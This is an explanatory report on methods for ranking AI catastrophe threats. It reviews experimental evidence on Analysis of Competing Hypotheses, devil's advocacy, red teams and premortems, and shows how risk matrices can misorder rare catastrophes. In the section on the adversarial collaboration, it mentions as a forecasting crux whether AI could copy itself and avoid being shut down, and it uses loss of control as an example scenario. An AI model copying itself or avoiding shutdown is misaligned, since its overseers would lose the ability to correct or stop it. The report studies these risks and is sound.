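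The analysts who used ACH had a mean absolute error of 0.26, compared with 0.21 for the others. Random numbers would have given an error of 0.33. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it. On this problem, ACH probably didn't help much and may have done some harm.

On average, the four probabilities added up to 177% with ACH and 154% without it, a difference that was again not significant. Scaling everyone's answers to add up to 100% removed nearly all of the ACH group's disadvantage in accuracy.

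Heuer intended ACH to rank hypotheses, so rank correlation is a fairer test of it than the size of the errors. The average correlation with the correct order was 0.29 with ACH (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.55) and 0.24 without it (−0.08 to 0.55). Both correlations are poor, and they are so uncertain that the trial can't rule out a moderate effect on ranking in either direction. Nine of the 25 analysts with ACH named the most likely tribe correctly, as did 8 of the 24 others who answered, while guessing would be right one time in four.

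ACH also produced many ties. Of the 25 analysts who used it, 20 gave at least two tribes the same rank, compared with 3 of the 16 other analysts who ranked all four tribes. One reason is that the rating scale turns exact percentages into a few coarse grades. Ties are little help to a team that has to decide which threat to prepare for first.

The ACH group was much better at judging which facts were useful. The researchers compared each analyst's usefulness ratings with a measure of how much each fact improves the chance of choosing correctly. The correlation averaged 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without. But the ACH group gained nothing from this knowledge. Its members who rated usefulness better gave probabilities that were barely more accurate, while in the other group the connection was fairly strong.

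The researchers suspect that ACH users consider each piece of evidence in turn but then have only a crude rule for combining them. Neglecting base rates probably hurt too. Only 3 of the 25 analysts with ACH used them, compared with 13 of the 25 without it.

Most of the ACH group did not follow the method they had just learned. Nineteen of the 25 counted evidence both for and against a tribe, and only five counted just the evidence against it. Only one applied the ratings consistently from fact to fact. Agencies also change the method. According to Dhami and colleagues, UK Defence Intelligence's handbook has analysts score how likely each item would be if the hypothesis were true and add up all the scores, so supporting evidence counts too. The trial therefore tests what happens when an agency trains analysts in ACH, which is what a manager needs to know, but it is weaker evidence about ACH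 followed exactly.

### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

The more favourable results come from small, early studies. In 2000, Robert Folker, a US Air Force master sergeant, compared structured methods with intuitive analysis at military intelligence centres. The Federation of American Scientists reported that he found significant advantages for structured methods. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), an entry in an online library of thinking methods, describes the evidence more modestly, as a small experiment in which a simplified matrix beat intuition on one scenario.

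Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested for the bias directly by measuring whether people who were confident in a hypothesis went on to rate new evidence as supporting it. ACH reduced this tendency among people with no experience of analysis, but not among experienced analysts, who had shown less of it to begin with. It did not make participants overall more willing to switch hypotheses. The study had only 24 participants across four conditions, so none of these findings is secure.

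Later studies found no such benefit. Martha Whitesmith (2019) tested the version of ACH that the UK intelligence community teaches and found that it did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people receive evidence. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and let them choose six of 24 questions to investigate. Some students learned ACH and the rest read general information about biases. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was no bias for ACH to reduce. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

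Otzipka and Volbert did produce a bias. They gave an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse to 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess witnesses. A letter told each participant that they were working for the defence, for the alleged victim's side or for the court. Those working for the defence picked out more evidence against the child's account than those working for the victim's side, and ACH made no significant difference. The control group also had to consider alternative hypotheses, as German courts have required since 1999. The experiment therefore tests what ACH's matrix and scoring add to considering alternatives, and leaves open whether considering them is itself useful.

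The layout of the matrix may be part of the problem. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 161 university students and staff a problem with two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence, already rated. Counting only the supporting evidence would lead people to choose the first hypothesis, while counting the evidence against, or both kinds, would lead them to choose the second. Of the people who saw the ACH layout, 62% chose the first hypothesis, compared with 67% of those who read plain text and only 39% of those who saw a matrix with the hypotheses in rows instead of columns. A team can easily put its hypotheses in rows, though this is a single result from one problem.

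In a second study, the same researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Two-thirds weighed evidence for and against, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. Many professionals may therefore have less of this bias than Heuer assumed. ACH would then harm their analysis if it made them discard supporting evidence they would otherwise have used.

Where confirmation bias is a problem, the evidence is stronger for training people about it directly. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts*, found that this training helped people whose work is close to threat ranking. Dhami and colleagues also describe a video game that gave players feedback on their own bias and reduced it for at least two months after a single session.

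### Vague and overlapping evidence

The tribe problem included exact percentages, which real investigators seldom have. Karvetski and Mandel therefore tested ACH with vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check, with one answer marked "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants, with ratings of their reliability.

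Before the cases began, participants put their own numbers on these phrases, so the researchers could work out what Bayes' rule implied for each person. Suppose a participant takes "likely" to mean 75% and considers the first informant 55% reliable and the second 95% reliable. The background check and the first informant point to a street artist, and the second informant points to a gang member. The odds of a street artist are then 75/25 × 55/45 × 5/95, or about 0.19. This gives an 84% probability of a gang member, because the second informant's evidence outweighs the other two sources combined.

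People who used ACH came no closer to such answers than people who used no technique. Both groups gave probabilities that were too cautious and answered inconsistently on pairs of mirror-image cases. The ACH group also tended to rate evidence as favouring one side when it favoured neither. This experiment measured coherence, not accuracy, but it counters the objection that ACH failed earlier only because the evidence was too neat.

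Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment they ran with Daniel Irwin on overlapping evidence. People using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence, and they did so even more when the overlap was easier to see. AI investigators could easily make the same mistake. If two safety tests use the same prompts, failing both is little more evidence than failing one. But the tests take up two rows in an ACH matrix, and each adds its own negative rating. For each pair of rows, a team can check before scoring whether the first result would have let it predict the second. If so, it should merge the rows.

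Using ACH may also make people overconfident. Product on Purpose describes a 2025 experiment by Otzipka in which 222 law students assessed an ambiguous homicide case. Those who used ACH became significantly more confident in their judgements of guilt but showed no reduction in bias. Such overconfidence could harm a ranking more than a modest loss of accuracy would, because a team that feels sure of its first choice is less likely to check it.

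### The case for keeping it

Wilcox and Mandel (2024), in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, reviewed six experiments and concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit for judgement and may harm it, though parts of it might help. They advise agencies not to make it compulsory. The review is not fully independent, because Mandel took part in several of the experiments. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, he and Philip Tetlock had called for competing groups of researchers to test such ideas, because scientists can become attached to their own theories. ACH has to some extent been tested this way. Whitesmith, Maegherman's group, and Otzipka and Volbert worked separately from Mandel, and none found that ACH reduced bias.

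Coulthart, who wrote *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, read the evidence differently. He concluded in a 2017 article that ACH was effective and had highly credible evidence behind it. But the evidence then included studies as small as Lehner's, and the larger trials that came later count for more.

Defenders of ACH can fairly object that the trials are still small and that many participants were beginners. The 50 UK analysts averaged 14 months in the job. However, Lehner's experienced analysts gained less from ACH than the novices did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people needed experience to benefit from it.

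The best argument for ACH is that the experiments leave out the part most likely to help. Real evidence is incomplete, unreliable and sometimes deliberately false. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. That is reasonable for the scoring, but less so for step 1, listing the hypotheses. The tribe problem came with a complete list, so the analysts could gain nothing by adding to it. An investigator's worst mistake with a new kind of AI incident may be failing to think of the true explanation. The little evidence on this point is discouraging. In studies of 27 junior engineers, those who used ACH did not consistently produce more hypotheses than those who used two other techniques.

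Heuer also recommended ACH for controversial questions, because the matrix leaves a record of what the analyst considered. This is useful if the record is accurate, but in the UK trial, 9 of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. A manager who read those matrices later would have misunderstood how the analysts reached their conclusions. Before accepting a matrix as a record, a reviewer should work out which hypothesis it favours and ask the analyst to explain any difference from their final conclusion.

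A looser structure may work better. A web-based experiment compared unaided reasoning, a technique with a fixed order of steps and a flexible technique called TRACE. People who used TRACE reasoned best. The fixed technique differed from ACH in that it had no matrix and let people count supporting evidence, and better reasoning does not guarantee a correct answer. But the result fits the UK trial, in which analysts mostly did not follow the eight steps they were required to use.

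A team could therefore keep the first four steps and replace the scoring. It would list the explanations and the evidence, remove evidence that fits every explanation, and write a probability in each cell instead of a rating. It would then estimate the base rates and apply Bayes' rule. It could also keep step 6, because 15 of the 25 analysts with ACH checked how much their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with 1 of the 25 without it.

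The participants in these experiments weren't investigating AI, but they had much the same task of choosing between a few explanations on mixed evidence. The main difference is that AI investigators have fewer past cases to learn from. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that bias has more influence where direct evidence is scarce, as it is in predicting the effects of AI. If that is right, people who work on AI threats need protection from confirmation bias more than most analysts do, and they have little reason to expect ACH to provide it.

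### From explanations to threats

ACH could not rank threat scenarios even if it worked perfectly. Analysts use it to compare explanations of which only one can be right, whereas an AI-aided pandemic and an AI-aided attack on a power grid could both happen, or neither. The ACH matrix also does not include the size of a loss, so analysts cannot use it to calculate expected loss.

A team that puts threat scenarios in the columns anyway will tend to rank the least-studied ones highest, because adding evidence can lower a scenario's score but never raise it. Suppose researchers have found eight reasons to doubt that a chatbot could help a novice make a pathogen, and nobody has studied whether AI agents could bring down a payment system. The payment system scenario scores zero and ranks first. To detect this problem, the team can count the items of evidence it has on each scenario. If the scenarios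 with the fewest items rank highest, the ranking may reflect a lack of research more than a high level of danger.

ACH is better suited to questions within a scenario, such as why a model did badly on a biology test. The answer can change the scenario's probability. Suppose the team puts the chance of a pathogen attack within ten years at 4% if the model has dangerous biological knowledge and 1% if it doesn't. If the team is 30% sure that the model has the knowledge, the chance of an attack is 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1%, or 1.9%. If it is 60% sure, the chance is 2.8%, which could be enough to move the scenario up the list. This calculation requires the probability that the model has the knowledge, which an ACH score such as −3 doesn't provide.

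## Challenging a judgement before it is used

Suppose the team has concluded that there is a 2% chance that a novice will use a chatbot to make a pathogen within ten years, and that the attack would cause $500 billion in losses. The expected loss is $10 billion, so this scenario ranks first, ahead of an attack on a power grid, which has an expected loss of $4 billion. Someone should look for errors in that ranking before anyone spends money based on it.

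Analysts commonly challenge a judgement in four ways. They can write down and question their assumptions, appoint a devil's advocate, give the analysis to a red team of outsiders, or hold a premortem, in which they imagine that they have failed and explain why. Any of these should end with a changed probability, a changed loss estimate or a written reason for changing neither. There is reasonable evidence that disagreement improves decisions, but much less that these techniques make probabilities more accurate.

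### The key assumptions check

Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper that relied on this check. The analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each, they weighed the evidence for and against, noted what information was missing, worked out what would follow if the assumption were wrong, and looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was. For each assumption, an appendix gave the analysts' confidence in it, any dissenting views, and how much the conclusion depended on it.

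The same steps can change a ranking. The 2% estimate for the pathogen might depend on companies that sell synthetic DNA screening their orders badly. Suppose the team thinks the chance would be only 0.4% if screening were good. If the team is 60% sure that screening is bad, the chance of an attack is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0.4%, or 1.36%, and the expected loss falls to $6.8 billion. The pathogen still ranks first. It would drop below the power grid only if the team were less than 25% sure that screening is bad, so the team now knows that it needs to check the quality of screening and how sure it needs to be.

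No published controlled experiment seems to have tested whether assumptions checks improve judgements. The case for them is that they take little effort and that hidden assumptions have caused serious mistakes. That is a decent reason to use one, but not to trust a ranking more after the check.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the group's judgement, whatever their own view. For the pathogen scenario, the advocate might argue that novices fail at laboratory work for reasons no chatbot can fix. If the argument is good, the group should lower its 2% estimate.

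Devil's advocacy has better evidence behind it than most structured analytic techniques. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. The literature review in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* also found that conflict tends to improve analysis. A 2023 review of three prominent techniques found support for devil's advocacy and brainstorming but none for ACH. However, most of the experiments used business problems or similar exercises, and none tested whether a devil's advocate helps people rank very unlikely catastrophes.

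Devil's advocacy does worse when compared with sincere dissent. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), teams like the technique because they want the stimulating effect of dissent without the conflict and dislike. To test whether they get that effect, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. In the first of two studies, people who heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view, so the technique reinforced the judgement it was supposed to test.

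That study left people unsure what the advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore added groups that knew the advocate's real opinion, which either matched the assigned argument or contradicted it. They also counted and graded people's solutions instead of looking only at their thoughts. Sincere dissent beat all three versions of devil's advocacy, including the one in which the advocate believed the argument. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

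Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In one, 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. Groups whose members truly disagreed were less inclined to look only for information that supported their favourite option, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. In the other, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates and could identify the best one only by pooling what each member knew. Groups that initially agreed on a wrong candidate almost never found the right one, while groups that initially disagreed did better, even when every member's first choice was wrong. This second experiment provides some of the best evidence on challenging judgements because the problem had a correct answer.

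A team should look for a real dissenter before appointing a devil's advocate. It can ask everyone to rank the scenarios privately, then invite the person whose ranking differs most from the group's to explain it. If nobody disagrees, a devil's advocate is still probably better than no challenge.

Challenging only the top scenario can also distort the ranking. If a critic persuades the team to cut the top-ranked pathogen scenario's probability from 2% to 0.7%, its expected loss falls to $3.5 billion and the power grid scenario takes first place. But the power grid estimate might have fallen just as far if someone had looked for flaws in it. The team should challenge several of the leading scenarios equally hard, and have someone argue that a low-ranked one belongs near the top.

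### Red-team reviews

In a red-team review, people who did not write an analysis try to find its errors and build the best case for a different conclusion. (AI developers also use "red-teaming" to mean attacking a model to find its weaknesses.) For the pathogen scenario, the team would give outside biologists and security specialists its evidence, but not its probability, and ask for their own estimate. If they estimate 0.5%, the two groups have to find out which evidence they read differently.

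The usual argument for red teams is that they could have prevented some past mistake. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Afghanistan, aimed at a supposed suicide bomber, killed ten civilians, including children. *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams* recounts that the Defense Department's review concluded that a red team might have prevented the strike. That is plausible, but the reviewers already knew that the target was wrong. A fair assessment would also need to measure how often red teams talk decision-makers out of correct judgements, which can't be learned from a review of one disaster.

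Agencies sometimes organise the challenge as a contest between two teams that each develop a rival conclusion in full. Artner and colleagues found a CIA paper that used this format to discuss a country's political future. The paper does not indicate whether the analysts really disagreed or had only been assigned their positions, a distinction that matters given Nemeth's results.

### The premortem

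The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem for plans. The leader tells the group that the plan has failed badly, and everyone writes down reasons why. The group then collects these reasons and revises the plan. People who would hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan can do so more easily once the leader has declared it a failure.

To use a premortem on a ranking, the team could imagine that, ten years later, the catastrophe it ranked thirtieth has happened. Members then explain how they missed it. Perhaps they had relied on tests of the previous year's models, or nobody on the panel knew how payment systems work.

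In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic, using either a premortem or another method, such as listing pros and cons. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did. The researchers didn't measure whether that confidence was justified, so the premortem may have corrected overconfidence or made people doubt a sound plan.

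Premortems can also distort the ranking of threats. Someone who has just written a vivid account of how a payment system collapsed will probably find that collapse more likely, for the same reasons that detailed stories and named causes raise probability estimates. Team members should raise their estimate only if the premortem revealed a route to disaster they had overlooked.

### What RAND found in real reports

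Laboratory experiments leave open whether structured techniques improve the reports that agencies write. Artner and colleagues examined this in a pilot study for RAND, reading 29 CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014, 14 papers that the National Intelligence Council had posted that month, and 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013. Only 18 of these 63 papers showed that their writers had used a structured technique, most commonly alternative scenarios.

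The papers that used structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes. Most of the others described only a future in which present trends continued, and did not question the assumptions behind it. One council memo depended on an assumption that the reviewers thought was open to challenge. But many papers without structured techniques were also very good, and several papers that included scenarios did not explain where the scenarios came from or what events would show that one of them was coming true.

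This is weak evidence that the techniques work. The reviewers did not measure accuracy, and they warned that their sample was too small to support conclusions about intelligence reports in general. The writers also chose whether to use a technique, so those who did may already have been more open-minded. The main finding is partly true by definition, since a paper built around alternative scenarios has to discuss more than one outcome.

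Almost everyone the RAND researchers interviewed, mainly managers and specialists in analytic methods, said that many analysts consider the techniques too time-consuming. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* reports a survey of 80 analysts at one agency, in which one in three never used the techniques. Analysts under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use them, but those who had been trained in them or thought them valuable used them more. A manager who wants analysts to genuinely challenge judgements may therefore achieve more by persuading them that doing so is worthwhile than by extending deadlines.

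### Correcting too far

Considering more outcomes helps people who were too sure of one, but it can harm people who were already too cautious. Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock raised this objection to structured techniques in 2018, and Mandel and Tetlock repeat it in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*. They argue that training warns analysts about overconfidence but almost never about underconfidence, so analysts may become less sure of everything, including judgements that were right. They also worry about noise, meaning random differences between judgements of the same evidence. Most techniques leave many choices to the analyst, so two red teams could push the same ranking in opposite directions.

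Whether this is a serious danger depends on whether people start out overconfident or underconfident, and the evidence conflicts. Mandel and Alan Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found overconfidence among 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. Some of the officials first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest, and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution.

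The two findings are compatible because Friedman's officials gave quick answers to a survey, while the Canadian forecasts came from an intelligence unit's regular work. A team that spends months on a ranking may resemble either group. It can find out which by giving its members forty factual questions and comparing the probabilities they assign with the correct answers. Friedman's surveys had 30 to 40 questions each, and each took about twenty minutes of staff time per group, including giving everyone feedback.

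The evidence for devil's advocacy doesn't refute Chang and colleagues. A group can choose the better of two business plans more often and still assign badly calibrated probabilities to their success. For a ranking, choosing the better option may matter more than calibration, as long as the challenge doesn't distort judgements of some scenarios more than others.

Rare catastrophes make it harder to know what "less confident" means. Friedman advises officials who think an outcome unlikely to treat its chances as closer to 40% than 10%. That advice fits his survey, in which 32% of the statements that officials considered 10% likely were true. The same advice would be absurd for a pandemic that a team considers 1% likely. Even raising the estimate from 1% to 5% would multiply the expected loss by five. Warnings about overconfidence could therefore push the least likely scenarios up the ranking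 without any new evidence.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The fullest test of challenging judgements about AI catastrophes is an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues ran it in April and May 2023. They reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and summarised it in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The participants sincerely disagreed and had far more time than those in the usual laboratory experiment.

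The project had 22 participants, 11 on each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts on AI or related subjects. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the organisers found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both sides read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

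Their views hardly converged. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. The final medians still differed by a factor of about 170, enough for one side to rank AI catastrophe as the top danger and the other to rank it much lower.

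Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned side 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They differed over what would follow. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Their estimates of the chance of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned side.

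The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether, by 2030, the evaluation group METR or a similar organisation would find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. A yes would worry the sceptics, and a no would reassure the concerned side. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. The concerned side's other top questions were mostly about alignment research, and the sceptics'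 were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were poor cruxes.

People change their estimates so little after an answer partly because they have already allowed for the answer they expect. Suppose a concerned participant considers a yes 80% likely and would put the risk at 22% after a yes and 12% after a no. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 22% + 0.2 × 12%, or 20%, so a yes would raise it by only two points.

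Small changes of mind are common when experts argue. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, mostly to settle scientific disputes. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% called it complicated. Past accuracy doesn't settle the dispute over AI risk either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from an earlier contest on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate.

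The project suggests that a long and honest debate may barely change the probabilities a team uses to rank threats. The team can still learn from the debate what to watch for. It should also report both estimates, because a single figure would hide that the ranking depends on whom the team believes.

### Signs of a ritual challenge

A challenge can become a formality that lets a team describe its ranking as tested. The easiest sign to check is that no probability ever changes. One challenge that changes nothing may mean the first estimate was good, and even serious challenges can have little effect, as the AI debate shows. But if twenty in a row change nothing, the critics are probably too weak or the authors aren't listening. To check this, the team has to record its probabilities before and after each challenge, and its reasons for changing them or refusing to.

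Another sign is that nobody has recorded any dissent. If members gave private estimates of 0.2%, 2% and 8% and the final document contains only "2%", the reader can't tell that they disagreed by a factor of forty. The document should include the range and the best argument for each end.

Finally, someone with no stake in the ranking should choose the critic, because an author will tend to choose a friend, a junior colleague or someone who already agrees. The critic should preferably be a person who disagreed with the ranking before the review began.

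## Scoring scenarios on a likelihood-impact matrix

Once the team has challenged its estimates, it has to combine each scenario's likelihood and harm into a ranking. Many organisations use a likelihood-impact matrix, or risk matrix, a grid that places each risk in a cell by its likelihood band and impact band. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* (2026) counts matrices among the most widely used tools for assessing risk because they are simple and practical. But a matrix can rank catastrophes in exactly the wrong order, even when every estimate is correct.

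### Building and reading the grid

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* explains how to build a risk matrix. The designer divides each axis into bands, typically between three and eight, and labels each band with a word, such as "remote", or a range of numbers, such as 1–5%. Five bands on each axis make 25 cells. The designer then gives each cell a score, a colour or both, and decides how people must respond to risks of each colour. In the oil and gas industry, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), green usually means that a risk is acceptable, yellow that it should be monitored and reduced if possible, and red that it must be reduced.

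A common way to score the cells is to number the bands on each axis from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers, which gives scores from 1 to 25. A team might colour scores of 15 or more red, scores from 5 to 14 yellow and the rest green. A manager reading the grid starts with the highest-scoring red cells.

The colours in a risk matrix express a judgement about which losses matter most. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) argues that they are meaningless unless the decision-maker chooses them, because two people can agree on a loss and its probability but disagree about how much they would give up to avoid it.

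### Three catastrophes in reverse order

Suppose the team has three scenarios for the next ten years and, unrealistically, knows the correct probability and death toll for each. It divides the likelihood axis at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, as the UK's national risk register has done, and the impact axis at 8, 40, 200 and 1,000 deaths. All the estimates are invented.

| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Likelihood × impact | Score | Expected deaths |
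|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided attack on a water system | 10% | 2,000 | 4 × 5 | 20 | 200 |
| AI-aided engineered pathogen | 2% | 1 million | 3 × 5 | 15 | 20,000 |
| Loss of control of an AI system | 0.5% | 100 million | 2 × 5 | 10 | 500,000 |

Ranking the scenarios by score reverses their order by expected deaths. The attack on the water system scores twice as high as loss of control, even though loss of control has 2,500 times as many expected deaths. On the colour scale above, the attack is red and loss of control is yellow.

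This happens because the top impact band has no upper limit, so 2,000 deaths and 100 million deaths both count as 5. Giving the same rating to very different quantities is called range compression. All three scenarios have the same impact rating, so only likelihood affects their order, and the least likely one comes last however many people it would kill. JPT gives a similar example from oil and gas, where a matrix with a top band for losses above $20 million would give the same rating to a $20 million loss and a $50 billion one, roughly the size of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout.

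The lowest likelihood band has the same fault. It covers everything below 0.2%, so a scenario with a 0.1% chance and one with a 0.0001% chance both score 1, though the first is a thousand times more likely.

### Multiplying ranks

A second fault is multiplying the scores. The numbers from 1 to 5 are ordinal, so they show the order of the levels but not the distance between them, like finishing places in a race. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would multiply "high risk" by "low severity", yet the same operation looks reasonable once each phrase has a number.

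Krisper illustrates the result with two oil leaks. A car that leaks half a litre a week rates 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, for a score of 6. A plane that leaks 100 litres every six months rates 4 for impact but only 1 for frequency, for a score of 4. The car ranks higher even though it leaks 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200.

The ranks understate differences in likelihood. In the team's matrix, each step up the likelihood axis represents about a fivefold increase in likelihood, but moving from rank 1 to rank 2 only doubles the score, and moving from 4 to 5 raises it by a quarter.

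Other formulas have similar problems. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix in which the likelihood rank counts for 40% of the score and the impact rank for 60%. A "highly likely" event with "marginal" consequences scores 2.8, and so does a "catastrophic" event that happens "almost never". Wall found no stated reason for scoring this way.

Even the direction of the numbering can change the ranking. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined 30 oil and gas papers that recommended matrices and showed one in use. According to JPT, 25 of the papers gave the highest number to the most serious risks, and five gave them the lowest. Suppose that, on five-point scales where 5 is the worst, risk A rates 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, while risk B rates 3 and 4. Multiplying the ratings gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 12, so B ranks first. If the team keeps the same judgments but reverses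 the numbering, so that 1 is the worst, A scores 1 × 4 = 4 and B scores 3 × 2 = 6. A low score now means a high risk, so A ranks first.

Thomas and his colleagues also varied the width of the bands and found that a small change could reorder the risks considerably. The colours were inconsistent too in most of the 30 papers, with some red cells holding smaller risks than some yellow ones. The researchers found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions about risk.

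### What Cox proved

Much of this criticism goes back to the risk analyst Tony Cox, who asked in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) what a coloured grid could guarantee. He measured likelihood and impact on scales from 0 to 1 and defined risk as their product. The blog post Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three conditions he set:

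- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a risk whose likelihood and impact both rise cannot go from green to red without passing through a colour in between.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size have the same colour. No grid can achieve this everywhere, so Cox required it only for red and green.

No grid can separate larger risks from smaller ones everywhere, because lines of equal risk are curves. If *x* is impact and *y* is likelihood, all risks of size *n* lie on the curve *y* = *n*/*x*, which slopes downwards. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts through cells, and each cell it cuts contains some risks larger than *n* and some smaller.

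For the same reason, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell covers values from 0.4 to 0.6 on both axes, and the cell to its right, which covers impacts from 0.6 to 0.8, is red. A risk near the top right of the green cell, with a likelihood and an impact of 0.59, has a size of 0.35. A risk near the bottom left of the red cell, with a likelihood of 0.41 and an impact of 0.61, has a size of 0.25. The matrix breaks weak consistency because it rates the smaller risk red and the larger one green.

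Together, the three conditions require every cell in the left column and bottom row to be green, and allow no red in the second column or second row. A three-by-three grid with three colours can then have only one pattern, with five green cells, three yellow and one red.

That grid is consistent but not very informative. The order of two risks is certain only if one is red and the other green. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, 12% of pairs (2 × 1/9 × 5/9) meet this condition. Another 43% share a colour, so the grid can't rank them. The rest pair a yellow risk with a red or green one, and the yellow risk might be the larger or the smaller of the two. Cox similarly concluded that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, possibly less than 10%.

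Cox's conditions are even less helpful for rare catastrophes. On a five-by-five grid with equal likelihood bands, the bottom row covers every probability up to 20%. All three of the team's scenarios fall in that row, so the conditions require all three to be green, even if loss of control would kill everyone on Earth.

The rule about the bottom row applies only because the row starts at zero likelihood, where even the worst harm poses a negligible risk. If the lowest band instead runs from 0.2% to 1%, a cell in that row can safely be red when the harm is large enough.

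### Worse than a coin toss

Matrices do worst when the more likely risks are less harmful. Cox showed this with a two-by-two grid that Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) describe in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* A risk is "high" if both its likelihood and its impact are high, "low" if both are low, and "medium" otherwise. Cox assumed that likelihood and impact always add up to the same number, so one falls as the other rises.

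Suppose each risk's likelihood and impact add up to 0.75, and the grid divides each axis at 0.5. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and an impact of 0.10 is rated medium because its likelihood is high, but its size (likelihood times impact) is only 0.065. A risk with a likelihood of 0.40 and an impact of 0.35 is rated low, but its size is 0.14. In this example, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so a person who uses the grid to choose the larger of the two will always be wrong, while a person who tosses a coin will be right half the time.

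Vatanpour and colleagues expect likelihood and harm to be negatively correlated in many, perhaps most, situations where people use matrices, partly because people have already worked to make the worst events rare. The team's three scenarios follow this pattern.

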